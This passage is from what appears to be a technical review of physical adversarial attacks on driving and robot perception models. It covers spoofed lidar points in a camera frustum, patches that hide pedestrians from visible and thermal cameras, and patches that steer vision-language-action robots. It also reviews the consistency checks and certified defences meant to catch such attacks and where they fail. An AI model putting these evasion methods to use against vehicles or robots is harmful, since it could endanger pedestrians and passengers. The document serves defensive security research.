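Here $K$ is again the camera's matrix, and $X(z)$ is the point at distance $z$, measured along the camera's axis. Changing $z$ moves the point nearer or further away but leaves it at the same pixel. The camera's box around a car therefore corresponds to a pyramid-shaped region called a frustum. False lidar points anywhere in this region project into the box, so they seem to confirm the camera's detection at a false distance.

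Hallyburton and colleagues simulated over 75 million attacks on seven perception models. When the false points ignored the camera image, three of the four fusion models produced a false object in fewer than about 5% of cases. When the points lay in the frustum of a real car 15–40 m away, nearly every car was vulnerable with every model. A car counted as vulnerable if any tested number and distance of false points worked, so a real attacker, who has to choose both in advance, would succeed less often. In one example, 20 false points 7 m behind a car caused the fusion model to move the car's box back, despite 238 real points.

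An attacker can also keep false points consistent over time. In one simulation, the attacker moved them steadily for two seconds, and a tracker accepted eight of ten false detections. The resulting track predicted a collision in just over a second. In another simulation, a one-second attack made the car ahead seem to accelerate away, which could cause the following car to speed up. In the physical tests, the laser device moved a cluster of false points steadily nearer or further away, but both it and the victim vehicle stood still.

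The attack may also get past LIFE, the camera–lidar consistency check that Liu and Park proposed. LIFE compares the sensors' detections in the image plane, where the false points match what the camera detects. It also computes 3D positions for a small set of image features, but Hallyburton and colleagues argue that there are no such features where the false points lie. They did not test LIFE against the attack, but they tested three other defences, which check for physically implausible lidar detections. Between 58% and 100% of attacks still succeeded, and the defence that stopped the most attacks also rejected most real objects.

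Comparing distances could make this forgery harder, because an object's distance and its size in the image together determine its real size. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 m tall and 25 m away is 60 pixels tall in the image. False points at 32 m would imply a height of 1.9 m, which is still plausible for a van, while points at 50 m would imply 3 m. A pair of cameras 0.5 m apart would be more sensitive, because the car's disparity would be 20 pixels, while an object at 32 m should have a disparity of 15.6 pixels. These estimates come from geometry, not tests, and assume that the attacker leaves the cameras alone.

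### Patches that hide people from visible and thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the heat a surface radiates, not the light it reflects. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) notes that attackers therefore can't simply reproduce a visible pattern's colours and fine texture with warm or cold materials. In *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) used the patch's outline instead. They cut patches from an insulating material that looks pale to an ordinary camera and changes the heat pattern in a thermal image, so both cameras record the same shape.

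The goal was to hide a pedestrian from two separate detectors, one for each camera. The attacker does not know how the detectors work but can submit images and receive confidence scores. A search program combines and alters shapes over up to 200 rounds, keeping those with the highest value of

$$J(s)=e^{\lambda\min(p_{\text{vis}},\ p_{\text{inf}})},\qquad p=\frac{c_0-c(s)}{c_0-\tau}$$

where $c_0$ is a detector's confidence without the patch, $c(s)$ its confidence with shape $s$, and $\lambda$ a constant. The progress $p$ reaches 1 when the confidence falls to the threshold $\tau$. The minimum matters because success against one detector is useless alone. A shape with progress of 0.9 and 0.3 has a higher total than one with 0.55 on each, but the second is closer to fooling both detectors. Using the total instead of the minimum lowered the joint success rate from 73.3% to 50.8%.

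The 73.3% success rate comes from digital tests on 120 pairs of images with the YOLO v3 detector. The rate was 69.2% for Faster R-CNN. Circles, squares and other ordinary shapes in the same place succeeded in about 5% of cases. In the physical tests, a person wearing the patches stood or sat in front of both cameras for 20 seconds in each condition.

| Condition | Frames in which both detectors missed the person |
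|---|---|
| Indoors, from the front at 4 m | 73.5% |
| 15 degrees to the side | 67.0% |
| 30 degrees to the side | 46.5% |
| At 6 m | 71.0% |
| Sitting | 61.5% |
| Outdoors | 57.0% |

Even in the attack's best condition, at least one detector found the person in 26.5% of frames. A tracker that bridges long gaps could therefore keep following the person, and the detectors would disagree in any frame where only one found them. The threshold also favoured the attack, because a detection counted only if its confidence reached 0.7.

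Later attacks use a wider range of materials and patterns. *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (2023) optimised a visible poster and a cold patch separately, then combined them, and reports success in physical tests. *CDUPatch* (2025) uses colour again, because differently coloured surfaces can also look different to a thermal camera. A neural network predicts the thermal appearance of each pattern, so the attacker can optimise one patch for both cameras. *MEC-Patch* (2026) uses emissivity, a measure of how strongly a material radiates heat.

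*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) optimised visible and thermal patterns together on a 3D model of clothing. It argues that earlier attacks left many physical settings unexplored. It distinguishes attacks on independent visible and thermal detectors, such as Wei and colleagues' attack, from attacks on detectors that merge the two images. Only the first kind directly tests a cross-check between sensors.

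### Attacks tested against a consistency check

Most of these attacks targeted detectors or fusion models with no check to raise an alarm. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) did include a check, PercepGuard. The paper's attack on lidar data slightly shifts the boxes around another vehicle, so that the ego vehicle predicts the wrong path for it. PercepGuard detected the attack in only 4 of 400 scenes from a driving dataset.

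This result shows the limits of PercepGuard, because the attack doesn't depend on a false class. The paper proposes checking whether the vehicle's apparent movement obeys the laws of vehicle dynamics instead. In Man and colleagues' simulations, the attacks did change the class, and PercepGuard performed better, even when the attacker also controlled the lidar and speed sensor.

*Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes an attack that adds a false object to the camera image and a matching cluster of points to the lidar data, using the sensors' calibration to align them. A check that looks only for a matching object in both sensors would probably miss this attack. But the test changed recorded data directly, so it does not show that an attacker could produce both effects on a road. Cao and colleagues had pointed out that separate attacks on two sensors need precise synchronisation. If the false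 object appeared in one sensor's data before the other's, a cross-check could detect the delay.

### How well the attacks transfer to other vehicles and models

An attack's success depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the target system. Cao and colleagues' toy car went undetected in 91–97% of scenes when tested on the model pairings it was optimised for, but in about 75% on other pairings. The rooftop object transferred less well. When optimised on XENITH, it hid 43.2% of cars there but only 12.6% on KITTI, where a random object hid 5.7%. The lidar attack can be carried out without any model, but the attacker must aim a laser at the victim's sensor.

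The visible–thermal patch was tested at no more than 6 m, which is too close to predict its effect at driving distances. The digital tests of the traffic cone reached 35 m, where a cone returns only about eight lidar points with the beam spacing used above. Models may sometimes miss an ordinary cone at that distance too, so a high success rate there is weaker evidence that the attack works than the same rate at 7 m.

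Fooling a detector also does not guarantee a crash. In *SoK*, a review of security research on autonomous driving, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) simulated stop-sign attacks under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. Results for the detector often contradicted those for the whole driving system. The cone did cause collisions in a complete simulated system, but no one drove a real autonomous car towards it.

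The cone and rooftop attacks date from 2021, so their success rates do not apply to current models. An attacker with access to a newer model could optimise a new object to fool it, but it is not known whether this would work. A defender therefore can't assume that a better detector has removed the weakness.

### Which combinations have failed in physical tests?

Physical attacks have defeated individual checks for consistency over time, pairs of sensors and, in one case, a fusion of three sensors. None of the physical attacks covered here defeated checks across time, viewpoints and sensors all at once.

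| Combination | Strongest physical result | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Camera over time | PercepGuard detected only 2.8% of attacks by FlyTrap, whose patches stay consistent over time | Checks that use more than the boxes |
| Camera from several viewpoints | Six-camera detectors missed 42–64% of a camouflaged car's usual detections | Whether two separate observers would miss the car at the same moment |
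| Camera and lidar | Both models missed a miniature cone at 18 of 20 positions | A full-size object in front of both sensors |
| Camera, lidar and radar | Two objects continuously hid a vehicle from a fusion system | A cross-check of the three separate estimates |
| Visible and thermal cameras | Both detectors missed a person in 46.5–73.5% of frames | Driving distances and moving cameras |
| Lidar points made to agree with the camera over time | A laser device moved false points steadily in front of a real lidar | A moving victim vehicle |
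| Time, another viewpoint and another sensor together | None | The whole combination |

These attacks have been tested least against a second viewpoint. The cone only had to deceive sensors on one approaching car, and Cao and colleagues suggest that placing cameras and lidars in very different positions might make the optimisation harder. The false lidar points depend even more on a single viewpoint, because they line up with the real car only along the victim's line of sight, and another vehicle's lidar would not record them unless the attacker targeted it too.

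## What can be checked when a model turns images directly into actions?

Most of the checks described so far compare boxes, classes, tracks or distances. An end-to-end driving model may output none of these, because it converts sensor data directly into a planned path or commands for steering, throttle and brakes. Similarly, a vision-language-action (VLA) model for a robot takes camera images, a written instruction and often the robot's joint positions, and outputs the next arm movement.

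If a patch makes an end-to-end model accelerate towards a pedestrian, PercepGuard has no track to classify, and the check by Chen and colleagues has no boxes to match against a second model's output. The command alone is weak evidence of an attack, because accelerating is correct on an empty road. A check can still use the images, measurements from other sensors, the model's internal features and its sequence of commands.

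### AD$^2$: learning to recognise attacked images

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, attacked two end-to-end driving models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the Carla simulator. Both models combine camera images with lidar data. The researchers changed only the images, using simulated versions of three attacks:

- Poltergeist uses sound to disturb a camera's stabiliser, which blurs the image.
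- SNAL slightly changes the pixels so that object detectors report ghost objects.
- ESIA uses electromagnetic interference to add coloured strips to the image.

None of these attacks uses a printed patch. The researchers measured the damage with a driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations. Blurring every frame lowered Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5, although the lidar data were intact. Blurring only every eleventh frame, about twice a second, still reduced Transfuser's score to 36. The weaker attacks had erratic effects. Interfuser scored 100 in some attacked runs, higher than it did without an attack, when it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. The paper gives one score per setting on a single 1,130 m route, so small differences mean little.

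The AD$^2$ detector runs separately from the driving model. Its input is six images, one from each of three overlapping cameras at two time steps 0.05 seconds apart. It works in four steps:

1. A small convolutional network converts each image into a list of 64 numbers.
2. A transformer, a network that relates each of its inputs to all the others, compares the lists from the left, centre and right cameras.
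3. A second transformer compares the two time steps.
4. A final layer labels the current images as normal or as one of the three attacks.

Sahu and colleagues trained AD$^2$ on 11,210 pairs of time steps, with 4,484 normal pairs and 2,242 for each attack. They tested it on 4,450 pairs from a different route, and it labelled every pair correctly, taking 0.16 milliseconds per pair on a graphics card. However, only 1,780 of the test pairs were normal. Even if these were independent, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 0.17% (at 95% confidence), or about 120 false alarms per hour at 20 decisions per second.

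The perfect score also doesn't show that AD$^2$ relies on consistency. Some pairs were attacked at both time steps, while pairs attacked only at the first counted as normal. To label all of them correctly, the network has to recognise distorted images and not just a change between time steps. CyberDet, an older detector that uses differences computed within an image, reached 98.1% accuracy on the same data, so the three attacks evidently leave clear traces in individual images.

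The tests of AD$^2$ covered only the three attack types in its training data and included no adaptive attacks. Sahu and colleagues argue that an adaptive attacker would need very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, but this argument does not apply to a printed patch, whose colours the attacker can control closely. A patch on a wall also appears in the correct place in each camera's image and moves normally between frames, so AD$^2$ may detect no inconsistency.

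### Learned checks and derived checks

AD$^2$ learns what to treat as suspicious from examples of attacks. A learned check can use traces its designers did not know about, but its response to a new kind of attack is hard to predict. Sahu and colleagues also tested two versions of a statistical method that detects unusual images without learning from attacks. Both versions detected every blurred image but none of the SNAL images.

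A derived check starts from a relation that must hold in the physical world. For example, when a camera moves, the image of a fixed point must shift by an amount that depends on the movement and the point's distance. The designer needs normal data to set a threshold but no examples of attacks, so the check can detect an unanticipated attack that violates the relation. The coloured strips of ESIA should violate this relation because they do not move with the scene, but a printed patch satisfies it because it is a real object.

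### Smoothing commands is different from checking them

A detector can also compare commands over time. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* tested patches on the driving systems Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD in the Carla simulator. The attacker could submit images and read the answers but could not access the models' parameters. Each patch took about 6,000 queries. In one scenario, a patch on a bus shelter was meant to make the system accelerate towards a pedestrian on a crossing. In the other, a patch on a motorway billboard was meant to make it turn right, towards a concrete barrier.

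The systems recommended the attacker's action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames with a patch, and an inappropriate action in 3.8% to 6.3% of frames without one. The longest run of consecutive errors averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames, depending on the system and scenario. The frames were half a second apart, so these runs lasted about three to four seconds, longer than the 2.3-second gap that Cao and colleagues recorded with an object detector.

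The paper concludes that temporal filtering is ineffective, which is largely correct for smoothing. Suppose a filter outputs the action that the model recommended in most of the last five frames, and the model makes the same error in seven frames in a row. The filter switches to the wrong action at the third error, one second after the first, and keeps it for one second after the last, so it delays the error without shortening it. A filter that required all five frames to agree would still accept the wrong action for three frames.

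A comparison with an independent measurement works differently, because a longer error gives it more opportunities to raise an alarm. Suppose a lidar detects an obstacle in the car's path at distance $D$ while the car travels at speed $v$. To stop in time, the car must brake at a rate of at least

$$a=\frac{v^2}{2D}$$

At 30 km/h, a car must brake at 3.5 m/s² to stop before reaching a pedestrian 10 m ahead. A command to accelerate therefore contradicts the measurement in the first frame, and the comparison does not require an object list from the driving model. The three systems had only one front camera, so the experiment could not test such a check, and its results are not evidence against it.

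Comparing these systems' written descriptions with their actions is a weaker check. In the crossing scenario, LeapVAD mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of attacked frames but recommended accelerating in 68.4%. If both figures cover the same frames, it did both in at least 16.6% of them, and a program could flag that contradiction. But the same model produces the description and the action from the same image, so a patch can corrupt both. Dolphins, for example, mentioned the pedestrian in 92.3% of normal frames but only 21.2% of attacked ones.

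*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested a similar comparison between a VLA model's written plan and its action. The check detected every attack that swapped the objects named in the text, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but only 8.5% to 38% of attacks that altered the image, at a false-alarm rate of 10%. The image attacks used perturbations or random noise rather than patches, but the result suggests that agreement between plan and action is poor evidence that the image is trustworthy.

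### Comparing image features with a robot's movement

In 2025, Xu, Deng and Zhang, in *Detecting Perception-based Attacks using Visual Odometry*, extended the geometric method of PhyScout from cars to other robots. Visual odometry estimates a camera's movement from successive images. As in PhyScout, the check compares the predicted and observed positions of keypoints. It then adjusts the robot's estimated pose to reduce the differences and computes the average remaining error. The prediction depends on the robot's estimated movement. For a point at position $M$ relative to the camera, it is

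$$\lambda\begin{pmatrix}\hat{u}\\\hat{v}\\1\end{pmatrix}=K\,(RM+r)$$

where $\hat{u}$ and $\hat{v}$ are the predicted pixel coordinates, $\lambda$ is the point's predicted distance along the camera's axis and $K$ is the camera's matrix. The rotation $R$ and the shift $r$ describe the estimated movement between the two frames. For a point on a moving object, they must also include the object's own movement.

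| Attack | What raises an alarm | Needs object detections |
|---|---|---|
| False motion data | A large error across the whole image | No |
| False GPS position | A sudden change of position while the error across the image stays small | No |
| Hidden object | A box disappears but the error where it should be is small | Yes |
| Mislabelled object | The class changes but the error inside the box stays small | Yes |

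A model that turns images directly into actions doesn't output bounding boxes, so only the first two rules can be applied, and neither would expose a patch. If a printed pattern makes a robot turn left instead of right, the motion sensors correctly measure a left turn and the keypoints move as expected for a left turn, so the two agree. A designer could add a separate object detector to supply boxes, but a patch might fool the action model without fooling that detector. Even with boxes, the last two rules need an earlier correct detection, as they do in PhyScout.

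Xu and colleagues report a detection rate of 99.5% and delays of 64 to 82 milliseconds in simulations that changed the internal messages of the Apollo driving system. In fog, the rate fell to zero because both the object detector and the keypoint matching became unreliable. Fast motorway driving caused false alarms because the check found fewer stable points. The researchers also drove a small ground robot towards printed patches, one on a door and one on a stop sign. The paper shows how the error changed in a successful detection of each attack but gives no detection rate for these tests.

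### Patches that mislead robot arms

Many robot arms carry a camera on the wrist, so the view of a patch changes with every movement. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared a flat patch with a patterned 3D object. Both were designed to draw the arm towards themselves and away from its target. The researchers attacked a small image-to-action network without language input. The table shows how often the arm went to the wrong object in simulation.

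| Viewing angle | Flat patch | 3D object |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 73.0% | 78.0% |
| 30–40° | 46.4% | 64.0% |
| 60–70° | 15.0% | 40.0% |
| 70–90° | 10.6% | 34.2% |

The flat patch lost most of its effect at steep angles, where it looks small and distorted, while the 3D object lost about half. An object optimised for one wrist camera still misled a robot with a stereo pair in 63.3% of simulated runs. On a real robot with a wrist camera, the printed objects drew the arm to themselves in 50% to 73% of trials, across four set-ups of 30 trials each.

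In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked two VLA models, Pi0 and RDT, which controlled two arms using one overhead camera and a camera at the end of each arm. They used a patterned sphere with a radius of 3 cm, visible to at least two cameras. It lowered the models' average success rates on 13 simulated tasks by 31.2% to 39.9%, and the attack also worked on a real two-armed robot. Success rates still fell considerably when only one camera could see the sphere. Having both overhead and arm-mounted cameras therefore did not protect the models. But each model combines the images into one decision, so the tests don't show whether the images would have given conflicting results if a system had processed them separately.

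Other attacks on VLA models produce little flicker that a check over time could detect. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues made a fixed patch using only the beginning of a robot's movement, and it still worked in later frames, both in simulation and on real robots. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) randomly varied a patch's position, skew and rotation during optimisation so that one pattern would work over time and from different viewpoints. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes natural-looking patches that steer a robot towards a chosen action whenever they are visible.

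Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, presented an attack that disrupts a model's internal representation of the image and requires no prior knowledge of the model's architecture or the robot arm.

According to *Detect and Suppress* (2026), existing defences for vision-language-action models either process the image first or retrain the model. The paper proposes suppressing an internal feature linked to the patch only while a detector signals an attack, because constant suppression substantially lowered the robot's success rate.

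### Comparing joint positions with the model's features

Sensors in a robot arm's joints measure where the arm is, and a patch can't change their readings. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) compares this measured position with the position implied by the model's internal features. These features are more useful here than the image keypoints used in the visual-odometry check, because a patch that fools the model changes the features while the keypoints still move normally. In some attacks, the features at the patch resemble those of a second robot, and in others the features of the real robot fade.

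The joint positions, the arm's known shape and the camera's calibration determine which parts of the image should contain the robot. The model divides the image into small squares and computes a list of features for each. Using normal images only, Wang and colleagues modelled the typical features of robot squares and background squares. For each square $k$, this gives a weight $\pi_k$ that rises with its resemblance to the robot. The weights add up to 1, and the disagreement is

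$$D_{PV}=\sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k\,\min_{j\in M}\|p_k-p_j\|^2}$$

where $p_k$ is the centre of square $k$ and $M$ is the set of squares where the robot should be. If 90% of the weight lies in the expected region and 10% on a patch ten squares away, the disagreement is about 3.2 squares. The expected position is derived from geometry, while the robot's typical features are learned, so the check combines both approaches without needing examples of attacks.

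Wang and colleagues set the threshold using normal images with random noise patches. In simulation, the check detected 97.8% of attacked images for the model OpenVLA and 93.8% for $\pi_0$, with false-alarm rates of 1.7% and 0.9%. The check was especially useful when the attack added a realistic picture of a second robot arm. The AUC for OpenVLA was 0.97, compared with 0.78 for the best of five image-only detectors.

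After an alarm, the system masks the squares outside the robot's expected region that contribute most to the disagreement. Under attack, OpenVLA completed at most 10% of its simulated tasks without the defence and 40% to 75% with it, depending on the attack and the set of tasks. In a physical test, a robot arm put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and 5 of 20 with one. When the defence was added, it detected the attack in all 20 trials, and the arm completed the task in 16. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for the real arm.

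An adaptive attacker can add $D_{PV}$ to the patch's optimisation objective. As Wang and colleagues increased the weight on $D_{PV}$, the patch became harder to detect, but its effect fell towards that of random noise. This trade-off favours the defender, but the test covered only one type of attack on OpenVLA in one set of simulated tasks.

The check may miss a patch that makes the model confuse two objects without disturbing its features for the robot. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this gap but expect such attacks to transfer less well between tasks. They describe another defence, CertVLA, which masks the image repeatedly and checks whether the resulting actions agree. CertVLA does not depend on the robot's appearance, but the model must run several times for each decision.

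The calculation also requires a calibrated camera with the arm in view. Turning the camera by 3 degrees made the disagreement larger than normal in most cases (AUC 0.85 to 0.88), so a knock to the camera could trigger an alarm. With a wrist camera, the gripper stays in nearly the same part of the image, so the joint positions are less useful for predicting where it should appear. A car's cameras usually have no moving part of the car in view, so this method has no direct equivalent in driving.

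## What does redundancy buy, and what does it cost?

The joint sensors in a robot arm can expose a patch because they provide a second estimate of something the camera also records. Engineers call this redundancy. Each sensor, together with the model that interprets its data, forms a channel. Redundancy has long protected systems against chance faults, but the usual calculation of its benefit is misleading when someone is trying to make the channels fail. Adding channels also leads to more disagreements when nobody is attacking, and the system has to respond to each one.

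### The probability that two channels fail together

If two channels fail with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the probability that both fail at once is

$$P_{\text{both}}=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures. With a failure rate of 10% each, both fail 1% of the time if they are independent and 5.5% of the time if $\rho=0.5$. At that correlation, when one channel fails, there is a 55% chance that the other has failed too.

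Correlation often comes from a common cause. Heavy rain can cover a camera lens and scatter laser light at the same moment, and a faulty clock can upset every comparison between sensors. Suppose a common cause disables both channels with probability $c$, and each otherwise fails independently with probability $q$. Then

$$P_{\text{both}}=c+(1-c)\,q^2$$

If $c$ and $q$ are both 1%, the result is 1.01%, nearly all of it from the common cause. Halving $q$ with better sensors would barely change this figure, while removing the common cause would reduce it to 0.01%.

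### Why an attacker changes the calculation

Suppose a patch always fools the camera and has no effect on the lidar. Then $p_1=1$, the correlation term is zero, and both channels fail with probability $p_2$, which is still 10%. The system is therefore only as reliable as the lidar alone, and the 1% rate from ordinary driving understates the risk tenfold.

An attacker who can influence both channels does better still. A failure rate from ordinary driving is an average over conditions $s$ that nobody chose to cause harm. The attacker looks for the worst condition within reach:

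$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[P(\text{both fail}\mid s)\big]\quad\text{versus}\quad\max_{s}\,P(\text{both fail}\mid s)$$

A system can fail far more often under deliberate attack than under random damage. In digital tests by Cao and colleagues, random dents hid a traffic cone from camera and lidar in 8% of scenes, and an optimised shape hid it in all of them. Years of driving among randomly dented cones would not have revealed how vulnerable the system was to the optimised shape.

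A channel adds protection to the extent that an attacker has to do something different to deceive it. A second identical camera protects against a broken lens but adds almost no protection against a patch. A lidar adds more, but each new sensor also gives the attacker another input to falsify. PercepGuard detected only about 73% of attacks when the attacker controlled all its inputs.

### Noticing a conflict, resolving it and driving on

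Redundancy can help a vehicle detect an error, identify the correct channel, and continue safely. Two channels provide only the first benefit. If the camera reports an obstacle and the lidar reports a clear road, the conflict shows that one is wrong but not which one. If two channels each output "obstacle" or "no obstacle" and are independently wrong 10% of the time, they disagree 18% of the time.

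Three channels allow a majority vote, which gives the right answer if an attacker deceives at most one channel and the other two are correct. With the same failure rates and no attack, the vote is wrong 2.8% of the time, compared with 10% for a single channel. If a patch has already deceived one channel, the vote is wrong whenever either of the others also fails, which happens 19% of the time. If the attacker deceives two channels in the same way, the false answer wins the vote. In general, if the remaining channels are correct, outvoting $f$ deceived channels takes $2f+1$ channels in total, while noticing a conflict takes only $f+1$.

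The vote also requires three channels that can detect the same thing. Camera, lidar and radar can all detect whether something solid is in the lane, but only the camera can detect the colour of a traffic light, so the three can't vote on it.

A designer can also choose a rule that favours caution. The table shows how many channels an attacker has to deceive under each rule.

| Rule for braking | To hide a real obstacle | To create a false one |
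|---|---|---|
| Brake if either of two channels reports an obstacle | Two | One |
| Brake only if both channels report it | One | Two |
| Brake if two of three channels report it | Two | Two |

With two channels, making it harder for an attack to hide a real object makes it easier to create a false one. Suppose an attack has an independent 10% chance of deceiving each channel. Under the cautious rule, which accepts an object if either channel detects it, hiding succeeds 1% of the time and creating succeeds 19% of the time. Making both kinds of attack harder than they are against a single channel requires a third channel.

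Sometimes the vehicle can drive on without resolving a conflict between channels. If one channel classifies an object as a pedestrian and another as a parked car, steering around it is safe in either case. If the channels disagree about a stop sign on a fast road, there may be no safe action, since stopping is dangerous if the sign is false and driving on is dangerous if it is real.

### What a certificate for several sensors guarantees

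Voting can also support a mathematical guarantee, called a certificate, that no attack within a stated limit can change a model's output. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) presented the first certificate for models that combine several kinds of data. It covers any change to up to $r_1$ elements of one input and $r_2$ of another, such as pixels in a camera image and in a lidar depth image, even if the attacker knows the model completely.

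MMCert randomly keeps a small number of elements from each input, removes the rest, and runs the model on what remains. It repeats this 100 times and outputs the label that occurs most often. The vote is between random samples of the same data, so it needs no extra sensors. If input $i$ has $n_i$ elements, of which MMCert keeps $k_i$, the probability that a sample contains none of the attacker's changes is

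$$q=\prod_i\binom{n_i-r_i}{k_i}\Big/\binom{n_i}{k_i}$$

In the worst case, every sample that contains a changed element switches from the leading label to the runner-up. This lowers the leader's share by $1-q$ and raises the runner-up's by the same amount. Apart from small rounding terms, the output is therefore safe if

$$p_A-p_B\ \ge\ 2(1-q)$$

where $p_A$ is a cautious lower estimate of the leader's share and $p_B$ a cautious upper estimate of the runner-up's.

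In one test, the model had to mark the road surface in KITTI images of 465,750 pixels each. MMCert kept 9,000 camera pixels and 1,000 depth pixels in each sample. The condition can't hold if $q$ is below one half, which happens with these settings once the attacker changes 36 camera pixels, even if the depth image is untouched. The guarantee therefore can't cover a patch of 6 by 6 pixels. To cover a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, MMCert could keep no more than about 800 camera pixels per sample, and the model would still have to recognise the road from them.

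MMCert improved on an older method that draws its samples from all the inputs together. In a test of identifying emotions from video and sound, MMCert guaranteed a correct answer for more than 40% of recordings when the attacker could change eight image frames and eight audio frames, while the older method guaranteed none. With ten changed frames of each kind, MMCert's figure also fell to zero.

Sampling each input separately lets the designer keep fewer elements from the input that is easier to attack. For printed patches that is the camera, although the main KITTI tests assumed that the attacker changes at least as many depth pixels as camera pixels. The certificate also doesn't specify the size of a real patch, which covers more pixels as the car gets closer. Running a model 100 times per image requires 3,000 runs per second at 30 frames per second.

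### The dispute between Waymo and Tesla

Carmakers disagree about whether to use more than one kind of sensor. The robotaxi company Waymo uses cameras, lidar and radar. Waymo (2024) announced a sensor set with 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars with overlapping views, and called redundancies "essential" for safe backup functions. In a blog post, Waymo (2026) argued that more than 200 million miles of driving had shown that cameras alone are insufficient for full autonomy at scale.

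Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, gives a slightly different reason for the extra sensors. Electrek (2026) quotes him saying the sensors are "not backups to each other". Lidar and radar still work in darkness and glare, for example, where cameras do poorly. A longer extract in Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short* adds that a leaf or branch can block a camera. Dolgov accepts that cameras alone are a reasonable choice for driver assistance or for roughly matching human drivers, but argues that their safety levels off before it is good enough for a driverless car. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says that visibility was far better with all three sensors than with one or more removed.

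Tesla relies on cameras. Fortune (2025) reports that its chief executive, Elon Musk, has for years called other sensors expensive and unnecessary. In August 2025 he claimed that they also reduce safety. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he wrote in a post quoted by Electrek (2025), adding that Tesla had turned off the radars in its cars. He claimed that ambiguity between sensors was why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways. Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel. By February 2026, Waymo (2026) was describing fully autonomous driving on a growing network of freeways.

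Musk's question has some merit, because two sensors can reveal a conflict without resolving it. But removing the lidar leaves the camera's errors in place and removes the evidence that would have exposed some of them. The question also has a partial answer, since the sensors are reliable for different things. When their readings conflict, the lidar is usually more reliable for an object's distance, and only the camera has information about a sign's content.

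These arguments concern accidents and ordinary sensor failures, and neither side presents evidence about attackers. Unlike a dust storm, an attacker can search for an object that misleads both camera and lidar, so 200 million miles in ordinary traffic provide little evidence about such attacks. The mileage also reflects Waymo's maps, software and choice of roads, not just its sensors, and both companies are defending the product they sell.

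Waymo describes its system as sensor fusion, which does not by itself check one sensor against another. Dolgov says each sensor type has its own encoder, a network that extracts features, and the system then fuses the data into one view. Waymo (2025) also describes an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time. The company lists validation during driving as a further safeguard, and this could include a cross-check. Tesla's cars could also check for consistency using successive frames, overlapping cameras and the car's own speed, but not against lidar or radar.

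### How commercial cars responded to adversarial signs

Tests of attacks on commercial cars have had mixed results. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled one car's recognition system in real driving conditions. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models from popular brands and found that most attacks failed.

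The researchers reproduced three published hiding attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. Carmakers don't publish their models, so they optimised each patch on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and hoped it would transfer to the cars. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car. They tested each combination three times on the roof of a car park, at 5 mph in sunny weather.

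Only two of the 30 combinations (6.7%) worked. Both hid a stop sign from the same car, and both worked in all three runs. The original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6% between research models. A combination that failed all three runs could still have a true success rate of up to 63% (at 95% confidence), so the failures are weak evidence about any single combination. The pattern across all 30 is clearer, but it covers only patches made without access to the cars' own models.

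Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is one reason. They put a sign in view of a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past where it had stood. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign correctly in every run. A typical tracker drops an object after at most about three seconds, but these systems store a sign and its position until the car has passed it.

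Suppose the approach is long enough to give the car $m$ separate chances to store a sign, and the attack succeeds in chance $j$ with probability $f_j$. The probabilities of success against the whole system are then

$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{j=1}^{m}f_j,\qquad P_{\text{create}}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j)$$

With $f_j=0.5$ and five chances, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time because it has to work every time, while a creating attack succeeds 97% of the time because it has to work only once. Memory is the cautious braking rule applied over time, and it has the same drawback.

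The researchers applied this model to measurements of printed signs on research detectors. One published hiding attack, made with full knowledge of the detector, worked in 87.1% of frames on average, but its estimated success against a system with memory was 45.1%. A creating attack from the same earlier study worked in only about a third as many frames, but its estimated success was 87.6%. On detectors the attacks were not optimised for, estimated success was 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for creating. These estimates assume that the result in each frame is independent of the others. If the detector's errors cluster, as they probably do across successive views of the same sign, hiding is easier than estimated and creating is harder.

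Memory does not explain which cars resisted the attacks. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the only car that failed had memory. The patches may have transferred badly to the cars' detectors. A second sensor is an unlikely explanation, because the makers' websites and manuals mention only cameras for sign recognition. Stored maps can't have helped either, since the researchers had put up the signs just for the test.

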